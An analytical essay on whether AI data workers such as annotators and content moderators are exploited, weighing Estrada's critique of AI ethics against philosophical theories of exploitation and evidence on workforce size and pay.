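# Labour Exploitation, AI Profits and the Treatment of Capitalism in AI Ethics

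## The claim and the work it concerns

Artificial intelligence systems learn largely from examples, many of which people prepare by hand. Other people, often paid by the same suppliers, decide which posts may stay on social media. Both groups do data work, meaning paid human work that AI systems and online platforms rely on. Critics of the technology industry argue that its profits depend on treating workers like these badly. They also argue that the pursuit of profit causes much of the harm algorithms do to the public, and that researchers in AI ethics, the study of AI's moral and social effects, have avoided saying so. Defenders reply that data work gives flexible income to people who choose it, many of them in places where the alternatives are worse.

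Daniel Estrada of the New Jersey Institute of Technology gives a short version of the critics' case in *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020), a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Estrada wanted to explain why AI ethics was flourishing as a discipline but having so little effect on the industry it studied. Estrada mostly blames ideal theory, a style of moral theorising that works from idealised people and institutions and gives little attention to actual injustice. In one paragraph on capitalism and labour, Estrada writes that labour conditions "enable the astronomical profits regularly reported in the industry", and that the field has struggled to face capitalism as "the enabling condition of oppression, violence, and exploitation of marginalized peoples".

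1. Poor labour conditions enable the profits of technology companies.
2. The worst ethical failures in AI usually have a financial motive.
3. Capitalism is therefore an enabling condition of the harm: a background circumstance that makes it possible or likely without being the act that triggers it.
4. AI ethics rarely says so.
5. The silence comes from ideal theory, from a cultural resistance to criticism of capital (strongest in the United States), and from industry funding of the field.

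Estrada makes these points in ten continuous sentences, without the numbering or the "therefore". Estrada asserts every step and gives no figures for wages, profit margins or how much the field has published. The paragraph relies on two sources, an article by Ben Tarnoff on the tech workers' movement and a paper by Abdalla and Abdalla comparing Big Tech's influence on research with the tobacco industry's. This is a minor fault in a workshop paper whose author hoped to "get the discussion going", but it means the case has to be judged on evidence from elsewhere.

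The wording is also ambiguous. "Enable" could mean that the profits would disappear without poor conditions, or only that poor conditions add to them. If a company could pay twice as much for its labelled data with little effect on its profits, the conditions might still be wrong, but the profits would not depend on them. Estrada also does not specify whose labour is at issue. The only workers in the paragraph are tech workers inside the industry, who organise and demonstrate despite retaliation. It never mentions annotators, and it mentions content moderation only as one of the policy disputes on which the field has no common view. Applying the claim to data workers is therefore an interpretation, though probably the most plausible one, since software engineers at the largest companies are hard to present as badly paid.

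### Capital, capitalism and AI ethics

Estrada leaves "capitalism" undefined, though much depends on its meaning. Capital means assets that their owners use to earn a return: money, chips, data centres, software, shares in a company. People also use the word loosely for owners and investors as a group, and Estrada's phrase about capital "as a corrupting force" seems to depend on that looser sense. In *Discipline and Label* (2024), Smart, Wang and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google, use a related idea, the "capital relation" between a worker who sells labour and the firm that buys it. They argue that this relation looks voluntary but is really one of domination and exploitation. That may be right, but including it in the definition would assume what has to be shown.

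Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold most productive assets, hire others to use them, and compete to sell the product at a profit. The definition covers economies with strong unions and strict labour law as well as economies with neither. A critic who blames capitalism for a harm therefore has to show that the system causes it and that better rules within the system would not remove it.

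AI ethics here means the research field, with its conferences, journals and guidelines. Estrada means academic scholars, particularly those who present at the ethics programmes of the big AI conferences, and contrasts them with front-line activists. Union organisers and investigative journalists fall outside the field. Labour sociologists are harder to place. Smart and colleagues address their paper to FAccT, the field's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and speak of exploitation without hesitation, but much other research on data workers appears in journals of sociology or media studies. The charge of silence is true almost by definition if the field is defined narrowly enough, but much harder to sustain if it includes everyone who studies data workers.

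### One annotation task and one moderation task

Data annotation is the labelling, writing, ranking or correcting of examples used to train or test a model. Suppose a company that makes a chatbot wants to know which of two answers people prefer, and buys the comparisons from Scale AI, an American supplier that runs a website called Outlier. The chatbot company is the lead firm, meaning the firm whose product uses the data work, whether or not it employs the workers. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. The contractors' accounts make it possible to trace such a job from the lead firm to the workers.

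Outlier hides the client behind a code name such as Cabbage Patch or Jellyfish Rubrics, and most contractors never find out whose chatbot they are improving. They also sign an agreement not to discuss the work. New contractors train for a project and then wait for tasks. One in Portugal described people staying up all night to catch them. A contractor in India described the task as analysing, checking and comparing two AI models' answers to the same prompt. A timer runs on the screen during the work. Scale gathers the judgements and sells them as a product. The lead firm's engineers can then use them to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that predictor, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

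The chain of command is easier to see in an office. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) draws on visits to three sites of the outsourcing firm Sama in Kenya and Uganda, and on 46 interviews there with workers and managers. Annotators marked up street scenes for driving software and household objects for robot vacuum cleaners. Managers pass the client's instructions to the annotators, and quality checkers review the output. When a checker finds a case that the instructions do not cover, the client is told and can amend them. The client can also send a whole batch back for revision, which someone who buys from an open website usually cannot do.

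Content moderation is reviewing posts, images, videos or model outputs to decide what may stay. Software usually checks the content first by matching images against known illegal material, looking for banned words and applying classifiers, models that sort content into categories. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, describe how these tools have trouble with slang, mixed languages and languages with little training data, which is one reason companies still need people. Items the software cannot settle can go to a moderator in another country. Meta, which owns Facebook, has outsourced such work to Majorel in Ghana, and TikTok has outsourced it to Teleperformance in Colombia.

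The moderator reads or watches the item, compares it with the lead firm's rules, and removes it or lets it stand. Du and Okolo report caseloads of 1,000 items in a shift, which would leave 36 seconds for each if the shift lasted ten hours. They also cite a former moderator who read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day. The moderator's decision takes effect on the platform and can also become a training example for the next classifier, so the same judgement may count as both moderation and annotation.

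Researchers disagree about whether content moderation and AI data work are one kind of work. Muldoon and colleagues leave social media moderators out of "AI data work" because their decisions do not feed into AI production. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, treats both groups as a single hidden workforce in the same international supply chains. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), by Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, several of whom belong to the African Content Moderators Union, does the same. The wider grouping suits Estrada's argument better, because the argument concerns the profits of the technology industry as a whole, and Meta's profits depend on moderated feeds at least as much as on chatbots. Casilli's *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and counts the unpaid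 activity of ordinary users, such as identifying traffic lights to prove they are human. Data work in the narrower sense covers only paid work. Whether an unpaid click is labour is a separate question that evidence on wages and working conditions cannot settle.

### Offices, platforms and marketplaces for experts

Lead firms outsource much of this work. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written by Margarida Silva for the Dutch research group SOMO, uses press reports, union statements and company publications to link Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 suppliers in total. Amazon had 18, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. The real totals are probably higher, because Silva could use only public sources, and Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Twenty of the 30 suppliers have their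 headquarters in the United States, but their workers may be elsewhere.

Some of the suppliers are outsourcing firms, which employ data workers, usually in offices, and sell their work to lead firms. People in the trade often call them BPOs, for business process outsourcing. They cost more than websites, and Muldoon and colleagues explain that the extra money buys supervision, tighter security for sensitive data, and staff trained in a particular kind of labelling. At Sama, managers kept records of who was skilled at what, and a large share of the workers had been there for at least three to five years.

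A crowdwork platform is a website where clients post tasks for remote contractors, who are often paid per task. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005, was the model for most later platforms. Any eligible worker may take a task, and the client judges the result. If the client thinks the work is poor, the worker may get nothing. Many people work on several platforms. AFP (2025) spoke to Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five labelling platforms at between five and 25 US cents a task.

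Marketplaces for experts are newer, and the typology by Muldoon and colleagues has no separate category for them. They have grown partly because software has taken over some of the simple labelling. As early as 2023, a study by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT annotated text better than crowdworkers, for about a twentieth of the cost. Lead firms increasingly want the judgement of people who know medicine, law or programming, and the marketplaces find such people and match them to projects. These experts are generally contractors, as crowdworkers are, and Silva classes Scale AI and Mercor, a supplier that recruits professionals, as crowdwork. Expert marketplaces differ in whom they recruit and for what. Scale runs both kinds of site, Outlier for people with specialist knowledge and Remotasks for other labellers. According to one investigation that Du and Okolo cite, Remotasks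 labellers in Kenya did not know that Scale owned the site.

The fullest picture of the better-qualified workforce comes from a source close to the industry, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale hosts on its website. The consultancy surveyed 914 American contractors on Outlier. Of these, 84 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the US workforce. More than four in ten had a master's or a doctorate, and 94 per cent had other professional or academic commitments. Asked what drew them to the work, 94 per cent mentioned income and 91 per cent flexibility. Nearly three in four hoped to use what they had learned in a later job in AI or technology.

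By contrast, none of the contractors AlgorithmWatch's reporters spoke to saw the work as a career opportunity, and one called it a desperate way to get money while unemployed. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can hope to move on to a better job and still see no future in the present one. The samples are also different, since the survey covered American contractors active on a single company's platform, while AlgorithmWatch interviewed people on four continents who agreed to talk to investigative journalists. Neither sample represents the whole workforce, and the American survey is no basis for conclusions about annotators in Nairobi.

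Buyers and suppliers are also becoming less distinct. Microsoft runs an in-house crowdwork platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, and suppliers such as Appen connect workers to it. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, which sold annotation to Meta's rivals. Google soon cut its ties with Scale.

### How many people do data work

Nobody knows precisely how many people do data work. The most widely circulated figure, 154 to 435 million, comes from *Working without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023), a World Bank study of online gig work, meaning paid tasks that people find through a website and deliver over the internet without being the website's employees. The study covers software developers, logo designers, translators and bookkeepers, and microtasks such as image tagging are one of its eight categories. Du and Okolo nonetheless attribute to the World Bank an estimate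 of 150 to 430 million "data laborers". AlgorithmWatch correctly uses the number for online gig workers in general.

The range is uncertain even for gig work as a whole. To get the lower figure, Datta and Chen's team listed 545 platforms and found the number of registered workers for about 60 per cent of them. They predicted the rest from web traffic, then divided the total by 1.83 because the average worker has accounts on nearly two platforms. The result estimates how many people have registered, some of whom may never have done a task. The team put the number of active workers at around 52 million, and an earlier study by Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany put it at 14 million. However, the lower figure leaves out China, according to the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* slides.

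The team extrapolated the upper figure, 435 million, from an optional online survey in 17 countries that appeared when people mistyped a web address or landed on a dormant site. About 7,000 people completed it, 956 of whom did gig work. The figure includes people who spend under ten hours a week on gig work and earn less than a quarter of their income from it.

The World Bank range is a poor estimate of the number of data workers. It includes tens of millions of people who have never labelled data for AI systems, and it leaves out employees of outsourcing firms, such as Sama's annotators and Majorel's moderators, because they are not gig workers.

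Estimates of the number of annotators are smaller and no more reliable. Oxford Economics estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024, with another 9,000 in full-time jobs. It combined Scale's own data with an estimate of the size of the American market, so an error in either would make the headcount wrong. Estimates of the market vary widely. Oxford Economics puts worldwide revenue in 2024 at between $8.2 billion and $15.1 billion, while Silva quotes a market research firm that doesn't expect the sector to reach $10.2 billion until 2034. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk, but as with the World Bank's lower figure, it is unclear how many of them are active.

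AFP writes that millions of people worldwide feed information into AI models. That is plausible, given that there are something like 200,000 in the United States alone, but it is a journalist's rough figure rather than a count. Smart and colleagues say that reliable estimates are hard to find because statistics on annotators are often proprietary. The suppliers could presumably give better numbers, at least for registered and active accounts. Moderators are even harder to count, because the American estimate covers only annotation and the World Bank's covers only people who find work through platforms.

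## What makes paid work exploitative

Judging whether technology companies exploit data workers requires some view of what exploitation is. Broadly, to exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them for gain, but philosophers disagree about what makes the advantage unfair. On some theories a company can exploit a lawyer who earns $400 an hour, and on at least one it might not be exploiting an annotator who earns less than $2 an hour.

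*The Exploitation of Work*, Berkey's survey of the philosophical debate, first sets aside the easy cases, in which an employer forces people to work, lies about the job or withholds their wages. We can explain why these are wrong without a theory of exploitation. The difficult cases are jobs that people take knowingly and without coercion, and that leave them better off than they would otherwise be. Defenders of data work say that much of it is like this.

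### Surplus value

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx divides the working day into two parts. In the first, which he calls necessary labour, workers produce value equal to the wage that buys their labour power, meaning their capacity to work for an agreed time. In the second, surplus labour, they produce surplus value, which goes to the employer. The rate of surplus value is surplus value divided by wages (s/v), which equals surplus labour divided by necessary labour. Marx calls this rate "an exact expression for the degree of exploitation of labour-power by capital".

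Suppose an annotator works eight hours for $12 and produces $12 of new value in the first three. At $4 an hour, the whole day adds $32, of which the employer keeps $20. The rate of surplus value is 20/12, or about 167 per cent. The ratio of surplus to necessary labour is the same, at five hours to three. Marx calculates a rate of about 154 per cent for a spinning mill with weekly wages of £52 and weekly surplus value of £80.

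The rate of profit also takes into account spending other than wages. If the day's work uses up $28 of computers, electricity and office space, the employer has spent $40 to gain $20, a profit rate of 50 per cent. Marx calls the $28 constant capital, because its value passes into the product unchanged. He leaves it out when he measures exploitation, since heavy spending on equipment would otherwise make any employer seem less exploitative. AI companies spend heavily on equipment, so on this view we can learn little about how they treat their labellers from a modest return on their total spending.

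*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026), a paper that introduces Marxist theories of work to designers of computer systems, stresses that exploitation consists in workers having to produce a surplus for someone else in order to earn a living, not in bad pay or conditions as such. Employers can increase the surplus by lengthening the day or by speeding up the work, as the timer on an Outlier contractor's screen may do. Doubling the annotator's pay to $24 would cut the rate of surplus value to 8/24, or a third, but would not end the exploitation.

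This makes Marx's account a bad fit for Estrada's complaint that poor labour conditions enable the industry's profits. If profit comes from surplus value, it depends on exploitation by definition, and no evidence about wages in Nairobi could count for or against the claim. Critics who object to pay of $2 an hour usually mean something else by exploitation, since they seem to think that $10 would make a moral difference.

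The arithmetic also assumes the labour theory of value, the theory that a thing's value depends on the labour time society needs to produce it. Most economists reject this theory. Cohen (1979), in *The Labour Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation*, argued that Marxists can do without it, because the theory and the concept of exploitation are irrelevant to each other. On Cohen's account, as Berkey explains it, capitalists exploit workers when they take any part of the value of what the workers produced without contributing labour themselves. But someone supplied the annotator's computer and found the client, and it isn't obvious that they deserve nothing for it. Berkey notes that most recent theorists of fairness allow the owners of capital some share.

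### Unequal ownership

The economist John Roemer traced exploitation to the distribution of property rather than to the workplace. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, describes the labour market as only one way in which unequal ownership of productive assets has its effects, though historically the most important. On this view, whether a worker is legally an employee or a contractor matters much less than it does for Marx, and a crowdworker with no employer can be exploited just as an office worker can.

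Roemer's test imagines groups leaving society. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, gives it in three parts. The rich exploit the workers if:

- the workers would be better off, in income and leisure, if they left with their own skills and an equal share per head of society's transferable property;
- the rich would be worse off if they left on the same terms;
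- the rich would be worse off if the workers left with only what they now own.

The last condition excludes people whose labour the rich don't use. Without it, a rich community would count as exploiting a poorer one even if the two had never dealt with each other.

The result depends heavily on whether "society" means one country or the whole world. An annotator in Nairobi would probably gain from an equal share of Kenya's wealth and would certainly gain far more from an equal share of the world's. International supply chains are a reason to use the whole world, but then nearly every worker in a poor country meets the first part of the test, whatever the job pays.

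Roemer (1985), in *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?*, concluded that there was "no logically compelling reason to be interested in exploitation theory". On his view, the important question is whether property is justly distributed, and exploitation is one result of that distribution. Vrousalis replies with the example of a person stuck in a pit, whom a passer-by could easily pull out but will rescue only in return for a million euros or a signature on a sweatshop contract. The passer-by exploits the victim even if the victim started with a fair share of everything and fell in through carelessness, so an unjust distribution cannot be a necessary condition for exploitation.

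### Unfair price

Most philosophers who write about exploitation now look at how the two sides divide the benefits of a deal. Simply comparing their gains gives the wrong answer in emergencies. Susser's *Exploitation in the Platform Age* borrows an example from Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who defends some sweatshop employment. A thirsty hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The seller gains $1,000 and the hiker survives, so by that comparison, if anyone has taken too much of the benefit, it is the hiker.

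Alan Wertheimer, whose work shaped the modern debate, measures unfairness by price instead. On Susser's summary, a deal is unfair when one party pays more than a hypothetical fair market price. Water costs a dollar or two where many sellers compete, so the desert seller charges the hiker several hundred times the fair price. Susser uses this case to argue that some exploitation is wrong because it degrades people, not because it is unfair, but Wertheimer's test seems to explain the wrong without appealing to degradation.

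Applied to wages, the test is whether workers earn less than they would if many informed buyers competed for their time. Economists have a related measure, the gap between the wage and the marginal revenue product, which is the extra revenue the buyer gets from one more hour of work. A price test has the advantage that evidence can settle it, at least in principle. Its weakness is that where labour is plentiful and people are poor, the competitive wage may be dreadful, and an employer who pays it still passes the test.

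### Domination

Vrousalis thinks exploitation is wrong because of how it uses power. One party economically exploits another when the two are in a systematic relationship and the first uses the second's economic vulnerability to take the fruits of the second's labour. People are economically vulnerable to those who own substantially more than they do. For example, someone who needs water and has no well is vulnerable to the owner of the only well. Vrousalis argues that using this vulnerability to enrich oneself is disrespectful, and that taking advantage of one's power over people in a disrespectful way is domination.

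Workers can be exploited even if they aren't desperate. Vrousalis adapts a case from Roemer in which two people own plots of land that each yield a decent living without work. One plot is far more productive when someone works it. Its owner hires the other person, who ends up slightly better off, while the owner grows rich without working. The worker could have refused and lived comfortably, yet both Roemer and Vrousalis judge the arrangement exploitative. If they are right, an American contractor with another job to fall back on could still have a complaint against a labelling company.

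The argument is weak where it moves from using someone's economic position to disrespecting them. Vrousalis admits that this step has no direct proof and appeals to examples such as the miners in Zola's *Germinal* and the children in *Oliver Twist*. Those examples involve misery as well as unequal wealth, so they don't show that a company degrades a prosperous contractor by making money from the contractor's work.

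### Structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, writing about sweatshops, doubted that blaming individual employers addressed the underlying problem. Berkey places Young among critics who deny that sweatshop owners can accept lower profits, pay workers more and stay in business. These critics think exploitation lies in the wider economic pressures that keep some groups vulnerable, and that the right response is to work towards changing those conditions. Maeve McKeown, a political theorist who builds on Young's work, defines structural exploitation as a forced transfer of productive powers from groups with inferior social standing to the advantage of groups with superior standing.

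A structural account of exploitation fits outsourced data work well in one respect. A firm in Nairobi that bids for labelling contracts may have little room to raise wages if rivals elsewhere will undercut it. But the account can also excuse too much. The firm at the top of the supply chain sets the contract price and may have plenty of room to raise it, so it would be odd to excuse that firm because the pressures are general.

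### Five cases

The theories differ most clearly when applied to the same people. The five compared here are an annotator in Nairobi who earns under $2 an hour at an outsourcing firm; an American lawyer whom a marketplace for experts pays $400 an hour to grade a chatbot's legal answers; a writer whose articles an AI company copied from the web without payment; someone solving a reCAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks website visitors to prove they are human; and a prisoner who labels data for a private company at a token wage. The verdicts below are inferences from the theorists' definitions, not the theorists' own statements.

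| Case | Surplus value | Unequal ownership | Unfair price | Domination | Structural injustice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator in Nairobi, under $2 an hour | Yes | Yes | Depends on what competing buyers would pay | Yes | Yes |
| US lawyer, $400 an hour | Yes, if the work brings in more than it costs | Depends on the lawyer's wealth | Probably not | Yes, read strictly | No |
| Writer of unpaid web text | No | Depends on the writer's wealth | Yes, if a licence would have had a price | Unclear | Depends on the group of writers |
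| Person solving a reCAPTCHA | Disputed | Depends on the person's wealth | Probably not | Unclear | No |
| Prisoner labelling data | Yes | Probably, but it misses the confinement | Probably | Yes | Yes, where prisoners come mostly from disadvantaged groups |

The accounts seem to disagree about the lawyer. If the marketplace bills the lead firm $500 an hour and has no other costs, it keeps $100, and the rate of surplus value is 100/400, or 25 per cent. On an eight-hour day, the lawyer works six hours and 24 minutes for the fee and the remaining 96 minutes for the marketplace. For Marx, this is exploitation, though less than the annotator suffers. On the price test it probably isn't, because competing buyers are unlikely to pay lawyers more than $400 an hour. Vrousalis seems committed to agreeing with Marx, since the marketplace or its client is far richer than the lawyer and profits from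 the work. Vrousalis even accepts that very rich capitalists can dominate merely rich ones, though this doesn't mean that the merely rich are in as urgent a plight as workers.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, whose essay appears in Roemer's collection, offers a way to describe the lawyer's position. Middle-class people often own less than an average share of capital, so others exploit them in that respect. But they own more than an average share of scarce skills, so they are also exploiters, and they can be both in the same hour of work.

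Roemer's test gives odd results for reCAPTCHA, since a poor person may count as exploited while a rich person who solves the same puzzle doesn't. Roemer might accept this, because he is concerned with the distribution of wealth. Anyone who thinks reCAPTCHA is a way of taking unfair advantage of people, whatever their wealth, will need another theory.

Prison labour is an easier case, but some theories explain it better than others. Marx held that slave labour and wage labour differ only in how the surplus labour is extracted, so prison labour can be exploitative on his theory even without a free contract. On the price test, the wage is probably exploitative because a prisoner can't look for a better one outside. Roemer's test is based on poverty and leaves out confinement, which an equal share of society's wealth would not end. An example from Vrousalis helps explain the role of the private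 company, which may itself have no power over the prisoner. One of three thugs robs a man who would have resisted a single thug, and he dominates the man by drawing on the strength of the gang. A company that buys prison labour draws on the power of the state in much the same way.

Four of the theories agree that the annotator is exploited, while the market-price test could go either way. A critic of data work in poor countries can therefore call it exploitative without first deciding which theory is right, unless they need to convince someone who holds the market-price view. That person will want to know how much power buyers have to hold wages down.

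### The defence from mutual benefit

The most serious defence of low-paid work accepts that the pay is low, but rests on what Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim, that a voluntary, mutually beneficial deal cannot be morally worse than no deal. Zwolinski has used this claim to defend sweatshops, pointing out that people eagerly seek these jobs. Berkey sets out the argument in steps, which apply to a labelling firm as follows.

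1. The firm may permissibly decline to hire a given worker.
2. The worker accepts the job voluntarily and gains from it.
3. A voluntary deal that benefits both sides cannot be morally worse than no deal.
4. So hiring the worker on these terms is no worse than not hiring them.
5. An action that is no worse than a permissible action is itself permissible.
6. So the firm may hire the worker on these terms.

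The argument is strong because critics object to sweatshops out of concern for the workers, who would often be worse off if the jobs disappeared. It would be strange if this concern led critics to favour firms that do nothing for the poor.

Critics can first dispute the facts in the second step. A worker who doesn't know what the job involves has not fully accepted its terms. Outlier's contractors mostly don't learn which company they are working for, though they may know enough about the tasks and the pay for their acceptance to count. Berkey adds that many workplaces with a reputation for exploitation also involve ordinary wrongs such as deception and unpaid wages, so the defence covers fewer jobs than it might seem. Critics can also object that people with no decent alternative don't really choose. Susser answers with the philosopher Chris Meyers's point that the employer did not create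 the desperate circumstances and has only added an option. That answer is weaker when the company helped to remove the alternatives, as Susser thinks Uber did by using investors' money to undercut its competitors. Lead firms don't seem to have contributed to unemployment in Kenya in a comparable way.

Most philosophical critics attack the nonworseness claim itself. Berkey illustrates their complaint with an employer whose welfare starts at 100 and a worker whose welfare starts at 10. After the hire, the employer has 110 and the worker 12. Both have gained, but the employer, who needed the gain less, took ten of the twelve units. Theorists of fairness say that producing something together gives each side a claim to a fair share of it. If two people bake a cake and one is owed a third, offering that person a tenth is wrong, even if hunger makes them agree. Refusing to bake would have wronged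 nobody, because there would have been no cake to share.

Proponents of this reply typically concede that low pay is not wrongful if the employer couldn't pay more and stay in business. Some defenders of sweatshops claim that this is usually the case, since competition has already removed the spare profit. In data work, an outsourcing firm on thin margins could be blameless while the lead firm is at fault, because the lead firm could afford to pay more for the contract but declines to. Berkey notes that some accounts blame the multinational buyer rather than the local employer.

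Others object to the nonworseness claim on grounds of respect. They argue that an employer who gets as much as possible out of workers treats them as mere means, while an employer who never deals with them does not. But someone who pays a few cents above the minimum out of concern for the workers does not treat them as mere means, and most people would still call this exploitation if the employer could easily pay much more. Respect theorists need a stricter standard, and Berkey points out that it can't just be a fair share of the gains, or their theory would be the same as the fairness theory.

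Berkey seems to sympathise with those who reject the first step, or a broader version of it. Perhaps a firm has no duty to hire any particular applicant but does have a duty to do something for people in the applicants' position. On this view, a sweatshop owner who could make $200,000 a year by paying as little as possible might have to settle for $100,000 and spend the rest on higher wages or other benefits for the workers. The owner still profits, so the duty is not very demanding. It is owed to everyone poor enough to accept bad terms, including those who don't get the job. This view accounts for something the others tend to miss, which is that rejected applicants help keep wages down, because the workers inside know that others would take their place. Contractors who stay up all night waiting for tasks on Outlier may likewise help keep down the pay of those who get them.

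The duty also has an uncomfortable implication for critics, because most people on both sides of the sweatshop debate think a company may simply keep its jobs in a rich country. If they are wrong, a lead firm that moves its labelling from Nairobi to Ohio to avoid a scandal is still at fault and may have made things worse.

Finally, the fifth step is less secure than it looks. Suppose someone is permitted to stay out of a burning building because of the danger. They go in anyway, find two children, and could carry out both with no extra effort or risk, but carry out only one. Saving one child is better than saving none, and staying outside was permissible, yet leaving the second child is surely wrong. When someone could do better with little extra sacrifice, what they do may be wrong even if it is better than doing nothing. A defender can correctly reply that higher wages cost the firm something,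 but how much is a question about the firm's finances.

I would not say that these replies defeat the defence entirely.

The fact that workers agree to a job and gain from it does not settle whether the pay is fair. This defence is stronger as a warning about remedies. Susser, following the philosopher Allen Wood, distinguishes interference, which stops the powerful from using their advantage, from redistribution, which gives the vulnerable better options. A ban on low-paid crowdwork is interference, and it could hurt the workers it is meant to protect if they have no better jobs to go to. Redistribution, such as a basic income, would make bad offers easier to refuse.

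### Whether producing data is labour

The workers discussed so far know that they are working. Some media scholars go further and treat ordinary online activity as labour. They build on Dallas Smythe, who argued that broadcasters sell their audiences' attention to advertisers. Susser reports that Christian Fuchs and Mark Andrejevic apply this idea to the internet, where users produce data and platforms take the value.

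reCAPTCHA is the best example for this view because solving the puzzle produces a usable product. Google, which bought the system in 2009, used people's answers to digitise books and later to label photographs. A user sued, arguing that Google had obtained free labour, but the claim failed in 2016. The court accepted that Google had profited but thought no reasonable consumer would expect payment for typing a word.

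In *Reclaiming Scientific Inquiry as a Tool for Workers' Struggle*, Sachenbacher rejects the idea on Marxist grounds. Sachenbacher is on the research team of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own conditions. Sachenbacher argues that users' data traces come from using a service, not from a wage relation, so they produce no surplus value. On this account, platforms profit by redistributing value that workers produced elsewhere, and the traces become useful only after data workers have processed them. This keeps attention on the people who depend on the work for a living. But the distinction between producing value and redistributing it rests on Marx's theory of value, which Cohen gave up. On Cohen's version, someone who transcribes a word for Google has made something of value that Google takes, which leaves the question of whether access to a website is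 fair payment.

Another argument for treating data as labour concerns bargaining power. Most people can hardly avoid using online services, and one person's data is worth almost nothing to a large platform, so nobody can get better terms by threatening to leave. Workers facing a large employer have a similar problem, which is a common justification for unions, so users might also need unions that can withhold data collectively. This is a reasonable case for borrowing a remedy from labour law, but it doesn't show that browsing is work. Users also usually have less at stake than workers, since people who leave a social network rarely lose the income they need for rent.

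The writer's complaint is better understood as one about property and consent than about exploitation. Writing the articles was labour, but the writer did it for readers or for a publisher, and the AI company used the finished text. Marx allowed that materials, like land and the sea, may cost an employer nothing without affecting how much surplus value the workers produce. The complaint would have force even if the text were worth very little to the company.

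### Old exploitation on new platforms

Susser finds that digital platforms have both invented new forms of exploitation and extended old ones. Exploitation in data work is mostly of the old kind, since crowdwork platforms pay by the piece, a practice much older than computers. But a small company can now draw on workers all over the world, and it can shift costs onto them more easily. Software lets an employer define work so narrowly that it pays only for the task itself. A ride-hail driver earns nothing while looking for a passenger, and a labeller can likewise go unpaid while waiting for the next task. Companies can also call workers contractors to avoid giving them the protections employees have.

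The newer forms mainly affect consumers. Some customers have always been willing to pay more than the marked price, but shops usually couldn't tell which ones. A seller with enough personal data can estimate what each buyer will pay and charge accordingly, while the buyer has no idea what others are paying. Advertising platforms have gone further by creating a relationship that barely existed before, between people and the companies that collect their data. In Susser's view, targeted advertising may exploit users if it works as its sellers promise, but if it works as badly as the writer Tim Hwang argues, the advertisers are paying for services that everyone else enjoys free.

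Susser is also careful about workers at first, saying that the charge of exploitation may not apply to drivers who really are just earning a little extra, though it does seem to fit those who depend on the income. By the end, Susser calls many platforms "fundamentally predatory enterprises" that capture value without creating much of it. The earlier argument doesn't support so general a verdict, because Susser's method is to ask, case by case, whether people are vulnerable, what their options are and whether the platform takes advantage of them. The answers may well differ between the American contractors on Outlier, nearly all of whom had other commitments, and a full-time annotator in Nairobi.

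## Pay, unpaid time and control in data annotation

Both of these workers have an hourly rate, or a task price that converts into one, but the rate is a poor guide to what they earn. Suppliers often don't pay annotators for the many hours they work before a task begins or after its timer runs out. Since the start of 2025, a trade union, several campaign groups, a development agency and a few academics have investigated how much annotators make and how suppliers manage them. They have the best evidence for the United States and the least for the countries where pay is lowest.

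### What annotators report earning

The most detailed figures are in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, a campaign group. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America and organises people who work for Google and its suppliers. The two groups carried out the study between April and July 2025. They tested a questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. They received 160 replies and interviewed 15 of the respondents for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

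Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks. The hourly rate is about twice the federal minimum wage of $7.25, but the annual total is only a little above the US government's 2025 poverty line of $21,150 for a household of two. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. More than half had at least one other job, so data work was not always their only income.

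Part-time employees, the largest group, earned least, with a median of $14.60 an hour. The median was $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. There were between 30 and 37 contractors, as AWU-CWA and TechEquity give their share as both 19 and 23 per cent. Contractors pay the employer's half of US payroll tax as well as their own, which costs them roughly an extra $1.45 an hour, and they did more unpaid training than employees. Even so, low pay in American data work is not just a result of classifying workers as contractors.

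Pay in Africa and Asia is much lower, and the figures are less direct. For its report for GIZ, the Aapti Institute consulted organisers, researchers, journalists and policy specialists, interviewed experts and reviewed published work, but did not survey workers. It cites other publications for its wage figures, $2 an hour in some cases and $1.50 in others, and for its comparison between American contractors, who earned around $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, and Kenyans, who earned under $2 for similar work.

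The press release *GFI Report Exposes Systematic Labor Violations in Global Data Supply Chains* (2026) also covers East Africa. In it, the Global Fairness Initiative, a Washington NGO, announced its study of data workers and reported that suppliers often deliberately misclassify workers as contractors, that wages often fall below a living wage, and that some pay depends on unstable bonuses. The release gives no wage figures or sample size, so it supports GIZ's description but doesn't show how common these conditions are.

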